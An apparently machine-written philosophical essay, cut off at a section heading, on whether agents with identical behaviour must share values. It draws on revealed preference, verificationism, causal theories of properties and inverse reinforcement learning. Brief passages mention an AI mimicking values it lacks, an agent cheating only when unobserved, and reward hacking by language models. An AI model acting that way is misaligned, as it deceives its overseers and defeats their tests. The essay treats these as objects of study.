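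Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies to the charge with a different view of explanation, on which we explain things by unifying them. A single choice makes more sense when we see that it fits a pattern shared by many others. This gives the behaviourist an explanation that isn't trivial, but the honest shopkeeper's sales fit the same pattern as the prudent one's, so we cannot use it to distinguish the two men.

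Beck also argues that patterns of choice cannot play the causal role that economists expect of preferences. Suppose someone jogs the honest shopkeeper's arm so that he hands over too few coins. This changes his behaviour at that sale, but we would not expect it to make him cheat the next customer. His fair dealings go together because they have a common cause, and we would have to change that cause to change his other dealings.

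### Values that describe and values that one could set

A good description of an agent's values may not help someone who wants to change the agent. The blog post *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (tsvibt, 2022) makes this point by distinguishing two kinds of values. Descriptive values summarise the directions in which an agent tries to push the world, which is useful if we want to help the agent by pushing the same way. Specifiable values would also answer counterfactual questions, such as what gave the agent these values, what would make it keep them, and how to change it so that it pushed the world in some other chosen direction.

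The clearest example of values as a separate part of an agent is an imaginary agent with a component that scores possible worlds. The agent searches for the action that it predicts will lead to the highest score. Replacing the scoring component would be enough to give it different values. Humans seem to have no such component. Many things in us help determine what we do, and none of them is simply "the values". Even the imaginary agent has to learn what worlds are possible before it can score them, and tsvibt suggests that this learning might change what it values.

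Interpretationists and revealed preference theorists treat values as descriptive. Clarke's remark about the voter shows that functionalists are committed to something closer to specifiable values, since they say that her utilities could in principle have been different and that her choices would then have been different. They need not know how to change her utilities, since someone can value honesty even if nobody knows how to make him stop.

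The prudent shopkeeper and the honest one have the same effect on the world if we look only at the change they give customers. Suppose the town comes to admire sharp dealing. The prudent shopkeeper now has a reason to cheat, because it would improve his reputation. The honest one can expect ridicule, but that doesn't give him a reason to cheat. Something else about him would have to change before he did.

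## The argument that identical effects mean identical values

If only the prudent shopkeeper would cheat in a town that admired it, the two men seem to differ already, while their sales are still identical. There is a short argument for denying this:

- P1. A value makes a difference only through its effects.
- P2. If two agents' values have identical measurable effects, nothing could show that the values differ.
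- P3. A difference that nothing could show is no difference.
- C. So the two agents' values are identical, and measuring the effects measures the values.

The argument is much better on some meanings of "effects" than on others, and the word can mean anything from a record of sales to everything a state of the agent would ever cause. Each premise sounds like common sense. It would be odd to credit a man with a value that never affected anything, and it seems pointless to insist that two men differ if no evidence could ever reveal the difference.

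A related argument appears in discussions of artificial intelligence. Some people worry that an AI system trained to respect human values might mimic them without truly caring about them. One response is to stop asking whether it truly cares, since no obvious test would settle the question, and to discuss only its behaviour, its reward function (which scores outcomes during training) and its value function (which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation). On this view, we may feel that the machine lacks something only because we can see how it works but can't see how we do. People who take this approach can make an exception for deception, where a system's behaviour hides its aims and researchers have to examine its internal workings.

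This is advice about what to study, so it is weaker than C. Anyone who makes the exception gives up P2 as a claim about behaviour, because they accept that two systems could behave alike while something inside them showed that their aims differed.

### Differences that nothing could show

P3 has a long history. William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that there can be "no difference any-where that doesn't MAKE a difference elsewhere". One of his examples is a dispute about whether a man who circles a tree goes round a squirrel on its trunk, if the squirrel keeps moving so that its belly always faces him. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The people arguing agree about how the man and the squirrel move, so once they agree on what "going round" means, they have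 nothing left to argue about.

P3 works well there. The dispute about the shopkeepers is different, because someone who says the two men have different values expects to find further differences between them, such as what each thinks about at the till.

James also borrowed an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Certain substances, called tautomers, react as if they had two different structures. Some chemists thought an unstable hydrogen atom oscillated inside them, and others thought they were unstable mixtures of two substances. Ostwald declared in 1905 that no experimental fact could depend on who was right. He thought the quarrel was as unreal as one about whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. In 1911, according to the encyclopedia entry *Knorr, Ludwig*, the chemist Ludwig Knorr prepared the two forms of one tautomer, acetoacetic ester, each free of the other. His result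 is good evidence that the ordinary substance is a mixture of the two forms.

Ostwald's principle may still be sound, but he was wrong to conclude that no experiment could show a difference just because none had yet. Someone who has only watched the shopkeepers serve customers could make the same mistake in asserting P2.

The logical positivists turned the principle into a theory of meaning called verificationism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces analytical behaviourism back to this theory. The early version was that a sentence is meaningful only if somebody could verify it. Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, explains why this is too strict. No finite number of observations can verify a law about all bodies at all times and places, though they can gradually confirm it. Carnap therefore came to require only confirmation, and Hempel, in *Problems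 and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*, describes a criterion under which a sentence need only be testable by experience "at least in principle".

Leitgeb defends a modern version that uses probabilities. Let P(B) be how confident a rational person is in a sentence B, and P(B|A) how confident she would be after learning A. Then A confirms B if:

P(B|A) > P(B).

If the inequality is reversed, A disconfirms B. Roughly, a sentence is meaningful if some possible evidence would confirm or disconfirm it. For Leitgeb, this depends on which evidence we choose to count and which degrees of confidence we treat as reasonable, so different choices can lead to different verdicts.

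The claim that the shopkeepers have different values passes this test. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is true. If their values differ, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one would keep a stranger's overpayment and the other would return it, compared with 1 per cent if their values are the same. If she sees this happen, she should raise her confidence that their values differ to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 90 per cent. The claim is meaningful even if no stranger ever overpays, because the criterion requires only that such evidence would bear on it. A behaviourist could try to avoid this result by counting only the sales already on record as evidence, but would then need a reason to exclude everything else.

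Verificationism also fits badly with the argument's conclusion, C, that the values are identical. Leitgeb notes that a sentence is meaningful exactly when its negation is. So if "their values differ" is meaningless because nothing could test it, "their values are identical" is meaningless too, and a consistent verificationist should refuse to say whether the values are the same. The verificationist might reply that "identical" is only a name for cases in which nobody can find a difference, but then C adds nothing to P2.

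Some philosophers reject any link between testing and meaning. Leitgeb quotes the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, who gives the example "undetectable angels exist". Nobody could test this sentence, but we know what it means and what would follow from it. The example suggests that P3 is a rule about what to believe and that we can't use it to prove that something doesn't exist, though the example gives us no reason to believe in such angels.

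### Evidence from inside the head

Putnam thought P3 was mistaken too, but he answered behaviourists without relying on that. His X-worlders feel pain and pretend not to know what pain is. A behaviourist will say that the story makes them impossible to distinguish from people who really don't know. Putnam replied that the story only rules out distinguishing them by their overt behaviour, and that we might still do so by examining their brains.

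Putnam first suggested looking in the X-worlders' brains for the characteristic spike of electrical activity that goes with pain in human beings. The behaviourist can object that scientists have checked this correlation only in ordinary people, and that X-worlders may not be ordinary. Putnam accepted this objection because such a spike could have almost any cause.

Putnam then imagined that scientists discover a new kind of brain wave in humans, the V-wave, and learn to decode it into people's unspoken thoughts. The same method turns the V-waves of X-worlders into coherent English, in which they complain to themselves of unbearable pain. Chance does not produce coherent English, so the obvious explanation is that these are their thoughts. If the behaviourist still objects that nobody has verified the method on X-worlders, Putnam compares him to someone who won't believe there is cadmium in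 the sun. Astronomers accept certain lines in the spectrum of sunlight as evidence of cadmium there, although they have only checked on Earth that heated cadmium produces these lines.

A behaviourist might suspect Putnam of redefining "pain" as a certain state of the brain. Putnam answered by imagining a further discovery: X-worlders, unlike humans, also give off W-waves, which decode into gloating about how the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings. Scientists would then doubt that the X-worlders were in pain. If they had defined pain as the brain state, this discovery would have given them no reason to doubt it.

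Putnam also gave an example of philosophers being too quick to say that nothing could show a difference. They often said that it makes no sense to suppose that everything doubled in length last night, since our rulers would have doubled too. But if the speed of light had stayed the same, we would have noticed this morning that light seemed to travel half as fast.

A decoder used on the shopkeepers might pick up "someone may be watching" from the prudent man and "she'll need that money" from the honest one. That would be good evidence of a difference that doesn't show in their sales, but less conclusive than the X-worlder's complaint, because a person can have a thought that doesn't move him to act. The god-fearing shopkeeper who has trained himself to feel concern for his customers might have kind thoughts at every sale and still hand over the coins out of fear. We would have to know what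 would happen if one motive were missing to find out which is responsible.

The behaviourist's one remaining good reply is that V-waves are effects too, so Putnam has not refuted P2 if "measurable effects" includes them. That is true, but the effects that matter are then no longer things the agent does.

### What Leibniz's law requires

C can look like an application of a principle of logic. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* states it as follows:

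∀F(Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y.

If x and y have exactly the same properties, they are the same thing. "Leibniz's law" sometimes refers to both this principle and its converse, that if x and y are the same thing, they have exactly the same properties.

The shopkeepers are two different men, so x and y must be the values that motivate the honest man and the prudent man respectively. If those values shared every property, they would be one value that both men held. But P1 and P2 are only about effects, and values also seem to have other properties, such as what they are directed at and how the agent came to have them. One man cares about honesty and the other about his reputation, and by the converse principle one such difference makes these two values, however many effects they share.

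A behaviourist could reply that what a value is directed at consists in the value's effects. He may be able to defend that theory, but it doesn't follow from Leibniz's law. Under that law, two things are identical if they share all their properties, which leaves open whether a value has any properties besides its effects.

Leibniz's own use of the law named after him gives little support to the argument for C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* discusses an apparent counterexample to the law, two drops of water that seem to share all their intrinsic properties. Leibniz answered that there may be a difference between them too small to perceive. He used the law to infer hidden differences between things that look the same, whereas the argument for C goes from a failure to find a difference to the conclusion that there is none.

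It is also unclear which properties the law covers. If they include "being identical with this drop", the law is true but trivial, since no second drop could have that property. Counting "being the value of honesty" as a property would cause the same problem, because we would already have to know whether the prudent man's value had it.

The law may be false if we count only qualities and relations that don't mention a particular thing. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres, which are distinct but alike in every such respect, including size, colour and temperature. This is less of a problem for values, which many people can share. Philosophers have traditionally held that two shareable properties can't be alike in every qualitative respect, though some now question this, according to the encyclopedia.

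### Whether a property is more than what it causes

The argument needs a reason to think that values with the same effects do not differ in any other way. Sydney Shoemaker's causal theory of properties, which he has defended since 1980, would provide one. Rupert (2008), in *The Causal Theory of Properties and the Causal Theory of Reference*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that a property could not exist without its causal features, and the second is that properties with the same causal features are identical. Only the second supports C. *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* (Shoemaker, 2011) gives a version of the second claim restricted to properties within the same possible world.

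Berenstain, in *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be*, calls the set of these causal features the property's causal profile. Valuing honesty seems to be a property people can have, so on Shoemaker's theory any value with exactly the same causal profile would be the same value.

Shoemaker argued that if two properties could have exactly the same causal features, nobody could ever know that two things shared a single property. One might answer that it is simpler to suppose that they do. In Shoemaker's example, a water supply is poisonous all day, and it is more plausible that it contained one poison throughout than cyanide until noon and strychnine afterwards. But he thought we could reason like this only because we assume that the same substance brings the same powers with it, and his opponents separate properties from powers. Sider, in *Quidditism vs causal essentialism*,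 replies that Shoemaker's opponents need simplicity only as a reason not to posit unnecessary differences, not to explain why the same property brings the same powers.

The two poisons are also a good analogy for the two shopkeepers. Cyanide and strychnine have different causal profiles, but someone who recorded only whether the drinkers died would get the same result from both. Shoemaker's theory does not imply that cyanide and strychnine are the same poison, or that two motives are the same because both lead a shopkeeper to give correct change.

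On the opposing view, a property has something beyond its causal profile, which philosophers call a quiddity. Hawthorne (2001), in *Causal Structuralism*, imagines two kinds of negative charge that have exactly the same causal powers. Some of the particles we call negatively charged would have one kind and some the other, and no instrument could distinguish them.

Hawthorne doesn't think we can rule this out just because we could never detect it. Similar reasoning would rule out physical objects, since we can't prove that we aren't brains in vats. He finds it more persuasive to argue that we have no reason to believe in quiddities because science never needs them. This is a sensible reason to leave them out of a theory, though it doesn't prove that they don't exist.

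Rupert makes a related objection to an argument of Shoemaker's about language. Shoemaker claimed that if two properties had the same causal features, we could never refer to one and not the other, and concluded that there are no such pairs. Rupert replies that a chemical element might form only at the end of the universe, in conditions nobody could survive. No human would ever be able to name it, but it would still be an element. By the same reasoning, a difference can exist even if nobody can have access to it, which P3 denies.

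The philosopher Robert Black, whom Sider quotes, gives a better defence of something like P3. If the world had come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, its inhabitants couldn't find this out, but they would be missing a truth. If instead two of the basic properties of quarks had swapped their causal roles, then according to Black the inhabitants of that world could know every truth about it, and their knowledge would seem just like ours would if we knew everything about our world. He concludes that there is no real difference between that world and ours. On this view, a supposed difference is suspect if even complete knowledge would leave it out. Complete knowledge would include the difference between the shopkeepers, since anyone who knew everything about them would know that one of them thinks about witnesses.

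Even a perfect match between properties and powers might not make them identical. *Goodbye, Humean Supervenience* argues, in support of Shoemaker, that each intrinsic property of an object necessarily goes with a unique causal power. To conclude that the properties are powers, it must also assume that properties which necessarily go together are the same property.

Another of Hawthorne's examples is a stronger objection to the argument about values, because it works even if Shoemaker is right. In this example, two kinds of negative charge would behave differently only in the presence of a certain property, which nothing ever has. Every measurement will therefore come out the same for both. But their causal profiles differ, since these include what each charge would do if something had the property. So on Shoemaker's own theory they are two kinds of charge.

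Values can easily be like this. If the prudent shopkeeper never gets a safe chance to cheat, that chance corresponds to the missing property. A defender of P2 might reply that a safe chance could have arisen and shown the difference. But then "identical measurable effects" has to mean identical effects in every situation that could have arisen, and nobody has measured those.

Hawthorne also describes a case that is a problem for Shoemaker's theory. Suppose that A causes C, B causes C, and A and B together cause D. If we describe these causal relations without naming the properties, A and B have the same role. Yet they must be two properties, because having both has an effect that having only one does not. A similar pair of values is harder to think of, because values usually differ in the beliefs that trigger them. But if there were such a pair, they would be two values despite having the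 same role.

### The argument on each meaning of "effects"

If "effects" means recorded behaviour, P2 is plainly false. The shopkeepers' sales and remarks have been identical so far, but the two might act differently if a stranger overpaid in an empty shop tomorrow. The conclusion would also make their values depend on whether one of them happened to be tempted. They would have the same values until that happened, and then either their values would turn out to have differed all along, or the temptation would have created the difference it seemed to reveal.

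If "effects" instead covers everything the two men would do in any situation, the argument gives the right answer about most prudent people, but still the wrong one about the man who never cheats because he is convinced that every fraud comes to light. Putnam's decoder might reveal what he is thinking, so P2 is false on this meaning too.

No tester could check that two men match in this wider sense. Suppose the prudent shopkeeper would cheat in one situation out of every 10,000. A tester who puts him in 100 situations chosen at random has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. In practice the tester may be even less likely to catch him, because he cheats only when he feels sure that nobody, including the tester, is watching.

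The conclusion is considerably more plausible if the effects of values include feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour, because the worries of the man who expects every fraud to come to light then count as a difference. If two people matched in everything they would ever do, feel and think, few of us would say they cared about different things, though someone who thinks values are stored states still could. But including feelings and thoughts makes values harder to test, because the tester has to rely on what people say about their feelings.

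If "effects" means the full causal profile, C follows directly from Shoemaker's theory. Only someone who believes in quiddities, or in distinct values with exactly the same causal role, has much reason to reject it. Hawthorne discusses a version of this question in which God replaces the quiddity underlying your pain with another and leaves all its causal relations unchanged. You would still believe you were in pain, but Hawthorne thinks it is an open question whether you would be right. The same swap seems less troubling for values. If God replaced the quiddity underlying the honest shopkeeper's values, the shopkeeper would still chase after strangers with their change, lie awake over mistakes, and give the same reasons for both. There seems little reason to say that he no longer cared about honesty, unless caring requires a certain kind of feeling and the swap removed it.

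Anyone who uses the argument to defend a test of values therefore has to change the meaning of "effects" partway through. P3 is most attractive when "nothing could show it" covers every fact about an agent, but people can measure the effects only when those effects are a short list of observations.

We can give up C and still measure values. Putnam pointed out that many physicists treat length as something they can measure in countless ways but can't define exactly by any of them. We could treat honesty similarly. What a shopkeeper does when a customer overpays may be a fairly good measure of how much he values honesty, even though his valuing it doesn't consist in what he does.

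### When dispositions are enough

A behaviourist who gives up C can still make the weaker claim that we only need to know people's dispositions to predict what they will do. This claim resembles the rule that psychologists should study only behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls methodological behaviourism.

For many purposes he is right. A customer buying bread wants the correct change and doesn't need to know why she gets it. An insurer who covers a chain of shops against theft by staff can set a sensible premium from past losses, provided the shops keep operating in the same way. In such cases, asking whether each cashier is honest or merely careful would be a waste of effort.

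Someone who knew all of a man's dispositions could also, by definition, predict what he would do, since they include what he would do in each situation. But nobody knows them all, so we have to infer from past behaviour how he will act in new situations. Suppose both shopkeepers begin to sell by post to customers abroad, who can't inspect the scales and have nobody to complain to. We can't tell from forty years of sales over the counter how either man will weigh the parcels. If we know that the prudent shopkeeper deals fairly because he is afraid of exposure, we have good reason to expect him to cheat. A behaviourist can call this fear another disposition, but we would have discovered it by asking why he deals fairly, not by recording more of his sales over the counter.

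People also care about one another's values for reasons other than prediction. Suppose both men retire without ever having cheated anyone, and the town wants to honour one of them for his honesty. There are no more sales to predict, but the townspeople would still want to know why each man had dealt fairly. If they learned that the prudent one had only been protecting his name, they would probably choose the other. The prudent man never wronged them, but they would think he deserved less credit, and Kant took the same view. Similarly, we may blame someone less for a harmful act once we learn what he was trying to do, even if we think he would do the same again.

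Moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake, is a more serious case. A surgeon could learn to predict everything an X-worlder would say and do on the operating table without ever referring to pain. The patient would lie still and chat pleasantly throughout. If the surgeon concluded that no anaesthetic was needed, he would be doing something terrible to a person in agony, even though all his predictions about the patient's behaviour were correct.

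The same problem arises for beings that may or may not care about anything. If the lookup-table robot at the till has no values, switching it off costs its owner some money but does not frustrate anything the robot wanted. Switching off a creature that behaved in exactly the same way but cared about its customers might wrong the creature. Even with a complete list of what each would do at the till, the owner could not tell which of them he had.

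## How different values can produce the same choices

In simple models, decision theorists and computer scientists can work out exactly how much an agent's choices reveal about its values. They represent these values as numbers, such as a utility for each outcome, and then find which other numbers would have led to the same choices.

Many of the alternatives are just the same values in different units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent who assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four situations. If we subtract 1 from each number and divide by 3, we get 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with those numbers makes the same choices. In general, a utility function u leads to the same choices as

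u′ = αu + c,

where α is any positive number and c is any constant. Adding c is like giving the agent a fixed sum whatever it does, and multiplying by α is like counting in pence instead of pounds. Choices between gambles stay the same too, because every expected utility changes in the same way.

This doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do. But it means that choices can't show that one shopkeeper cares more intensely about everything than another, because doubling all of a shopkeeper's utilities wouldn't change any of his choices.

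### Bets on the weather

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses its bets based only on the products of its probabilities and utilities, so two agents can make the same bets even though they differ in both beliefs and values.

Suppose Anna thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/2, and a pound is worth 1 to her whatever the weather. Bill thinks the probability is 1/4, and a pound is worth 2 to him if it rains but only 2/3 if it stays dry. If a bet pays r pounds in rain and d pounds in dry weather, they value it as follows:

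Anna: (1/2 × 1 × r) + (1/2 × 1 × d) = r/2 + d/2

Bill: (1/4 × 2 × r) + (3/4 × 2/3 × d) = r/2 + d/2

Anna and Bill will accept and refuse exactly the same bets, but Bill cares three times as much about money in the rain as in dry weather. A bookmaker who assumed that a pound was always worth the same to Bill would be wrong about his values, and would also misjudge his beliefs by concluding that he thought rain was as likely as not.

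Economists call Bill's utility state-dependent, because what a pound is worth to him depends on the state of the world. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms for preferences like his and show that more than one set of probabilities fits the same preferences. They suggest an economic reason for choosing one set, but choosing it is a further decision by the theorist. *Realism and representations in decision theory* concludes that, if utilities and probabilities describe real states of mind, two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

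Two prudent shopkeepers can also make the same choices despite having different values. One thinks that a fraud has a 1 in 10 chance of being discovered and that disgrace would cost him the equivalent of £1,000. The other puts the chance at 1 in 100 and the cost at £10,000. For both, the expected cost of cheating is £100, so they resist the same temptations, although the second values his reputation ten times as much.

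Anna and Bill would choose differently if they could control the weather. Suppose each has a pound to keep whether or not it rains, neither minds getting wet, and each can switch on a machine that makes it rain. Anna has no reason to use the machine. Bill's pound is worth (1/4 × 2) + (3/4 × 2/3) = 1 to him now, but 2 if it is sure to rain, so he switches the machine on. Bets couldn't reveal this difference because they change how much money each person has in rain and in dry weather, but not how likely rain is.

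### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A bet is a single choice, but most conduct consists of many steps. Computer scientists model it with a reward function that covers everything the agent might do or encounter. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent and tries to infer its reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the inverse method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

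Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent in their model moves between states, and its policy is the complete rule for what it does in each state. A reward one step away is worth only γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Ng and Russell found the condition that a reward function must satisfy for a given policy to be the best one. Amin and Singh write it as

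(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states if the agent follows its policy π, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities if it takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and the inverse matrix adds up the discounted future rewards. The condition holds when the agent could never gain by departing from its policy for one step.

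If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. The honest shopkeeper's conduct is therefore consistent with his caring about nothing, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Watching him in new situations can't rule this out, because zero rewards satisfy the condition there too.

A more realistic model allows for some randomness, with better actions more likely than worse ones. An agent that cared about nothing would then behave more or less at random, so steady honesty is evidence that the agent cares about something. But Rawat and Rust point out that another trivial answer still fits perfectly: make the reward for each action the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Suppose a woman goes to work by train on 80 per cent of days and by bus on the other 20 per cent. If we give her a reward of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22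 for the train and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the bus, the model reproduces her habits exactly, but we learn nothing about her values except that she likes doing what she does.

### Praying, arriving and setting out

A less obvious change to a reward function also leaves behaviour as it was. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build on a theorem of 1999 about this change, which researchers call potential shaping. It replaces a reward function R with

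R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The function Φ assigns any number we like to each state, except that it must assign zero to states where the process ends. The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so over a whole journey the bonuses cancel. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route.

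Consider a pilgrim with γ = 0.9. Staying at home is worth 5 to him. Walking to a shrine is worth nothing in itself, but praying there, one step later, is worth 10. The trip is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and he goes. Now let Φ be 10 at the shrine and 0 everywhere else. The new rewards are:

Reaching the shrine: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

Praying there: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

The trip is still worth 9 in total and staying at home 5, so a pilgrim with the new rewards also goes. He seems to care about arriving, while the original pilgrim seems to care about praying.

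But suppose the shrine is locked. The original pilgrim would get nothing from the trip. The new one would get 9 for arriving, then 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 for leaving without having prayed, for a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If they knew about the lock, both would stay at home. By the theorem, no change to the road or the shrine will make the two men's best choices differ. They seem to want the same thing and to differ only in when they count it as a gain. That difference would matter if they became less patient. With γ = 0.4, the trip would be worth only 4 to the original pilgrim but still 9 to the other.

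Economists often attach rewards to a state and an action, regardless of what the action leads to. Rawat and Rust show that shaping then has a different result. The bonus for an action depends on where that action usually leads, and it stays the same if the world changes. In this version, a third pilgrim gets 9 for setting out and nothing for praying. As long as the road is open, he behaves exactly as the original pilgrim does. But if a flood destroys the bridge and they both hear about it, the original pilgrim stays at home for his 5, while the third sets out for his 9. Their different choices after the flood show that these two do have different values.

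The same problem can affect forecasts of how people will respond to a new policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily. Because the tax has varied little, economists who wanted to predict the effect of lowering it had to estimate what Danish drivers value. In general, two estimates that fit past choices equally well can give different forecasts once circumstances change.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

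Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function would go undetected even with unlimited data. The answer depends partly on how the agent chooses. If a pilgrim always takes the best option, his choices show that he prefers the trip to staying at home, but not whether the trip is worth 9 or 6. If he sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when the options differ more in value, how often he makes them shows how much more he values the trip. In the usual model, a pilgrim who goes on 80 per cent of days values the trip more than staying at home by log(80/20) ≈ 1.39.

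People's mistakes are also informative when they judge behaviour. Developers of AI systems often ask people which of two samples of behaviour is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's errors follow a particular formula, unlimited comparisons between all possible sequences of behaviour would determine the reward for everything that can happen. Judges who never made mistakes would reveal only a ranking of the sequences.

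If we see only the agent's policy, we also can't tell how much it values each possible result of an action. Suppose a ferry is equally likely to land at a north pier or a south pier. A passenger for whom the north pier is worth 10 and the south pier 0 will board as readily as one for whom each is worth 5. If the ferry starts landing only at the south pier, the trip becomes worthless to the first passenger but is still worth 5 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can be a severe problem, because a learned reward function can take any values wherever the new environment works differently from the old one.

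Papers from 2026 extend these limits to other settings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that however rich the data are, they can identify rewards for states and actions only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when agents interact, one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover the exact reward. It therefore aims for a reward that preserves how the agents respond to one another.

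Sometimes the remaining ambiguity is mild. *IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its training reward. The method determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so researchers can measure how much more reward one answer gets than another to the same prompt, but they can't compare answers to different prompts.

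### An agent who wants the opposite

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy π must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

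Every possible reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. The conduct of the honest shopkeeper, for example, fits at least four descriptions:

- He likes fair dealing and plans sensibly. This is the pair (p, R).
- He likes fraud and always does what he wants least. This is the pair (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.
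- He wants nothing and simply follows the policy. His reward is zero everywhere.
- He wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes at each moment. He gets a reward of 1 for that act and 0 for any other.

These four men would act alike in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the same data, doesn't help us choose between them. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must be at least about as complex as the policy, because we can get the policy from the pair with one short instruction, "apply p to R". But a short instruction can also turn the policy into the man who wants nothing, so he is about as simple as any fitting pair could be. The same is true of the man who wants only to do what he does.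 The honest man and the perverse swindler are about equally complex, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

The sensible description is probably more complex than the trivial ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A realistic planner has to include people's biases in detail. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of the buyers would have to include the size of that difference.

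The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer was a single character, so the argument applies only to languages that do not build in the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures of complexity that count a program's running time, and found that the trivial descriptions still scored well.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

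The perverse swindler may not be a real alternative. To a functionalist, a state that makes a man deal fairly in every situation looks like a desire for fairness. A programmer can write a route-finder to maximise a score or to minimise the negative of that score, and nobody would say that the two programs have opposite goals. The swindler differs from the honest shopkeeper only if the reversal shows outside his dealings, for example if he loves the thought of fraud and is miserable every evening about having dealt fairly.

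We can therefore rule out the swindler by assuming that agents mostly pursue what they want, as interpretationists do when they apply the principle of charity. Ordinary people are rational in some ways and not in others, so it is harder to know what to assume about them. Suppose a man resolves every January to save money and has spent it all by March. He may value saving and have a weak will, or he may value spending and enjoy making resolutions.

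Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable aim or an ordinary mistake, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a simple case. A man picks up a can of anchovies, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains tuna. If we already know that he hates anchovies, we can conclude that he made a mistake, but this inference depends on knowing something about his tastes beforehand.

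Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to make the assumptions more realistic. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people discount the near future more steeply. Researchers have built this and other biases into their models. An experimental study Skalse and Abate cite found that a wrong model of how people choose can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to produce an error-free model of human choice.

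### Watching the agent somewhere else

If we know how an agent plans, we can learn much more about its values by changing its surroundings, as the flood changed the pilgrims'. Amin and Singh describe a psychologist who watches a mouse in mazes she designs. They prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment needs only a small number of them to recover the reward as fully as possible. She still can't determine the reward's scale or zero point, or rule out the possibility that the mouse cares about nothing.

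*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for agents who choose with a certain kind of randomness, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments usually determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to several experts who share a reward but work in different conditions. The second paper also states that real people do not follow the idealised model.

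These experiments also test an agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that is known to aim for the better average outcome when it chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how the treatments work in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. If the AI's model of the disease implies that treatment 1 will succeed in four out of five of these patients and treatment 0 in one out of five, it will choose treatment 1. But another model, which fits everything seen so far equally well, implies that treatment 0 will succeed in four out of five and treatment 1 in only two. Past behaviour doesn't reveal which model the AI has, so nobody can predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases we can at least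 rule out some choices.

Observing an agent in varied environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The perverse swindler adapts to a new town exactly as the honest shopkeeper does, and the man who wants nothing follows a policy that already specifies what to do in every town.

### Whether simplicity can still help

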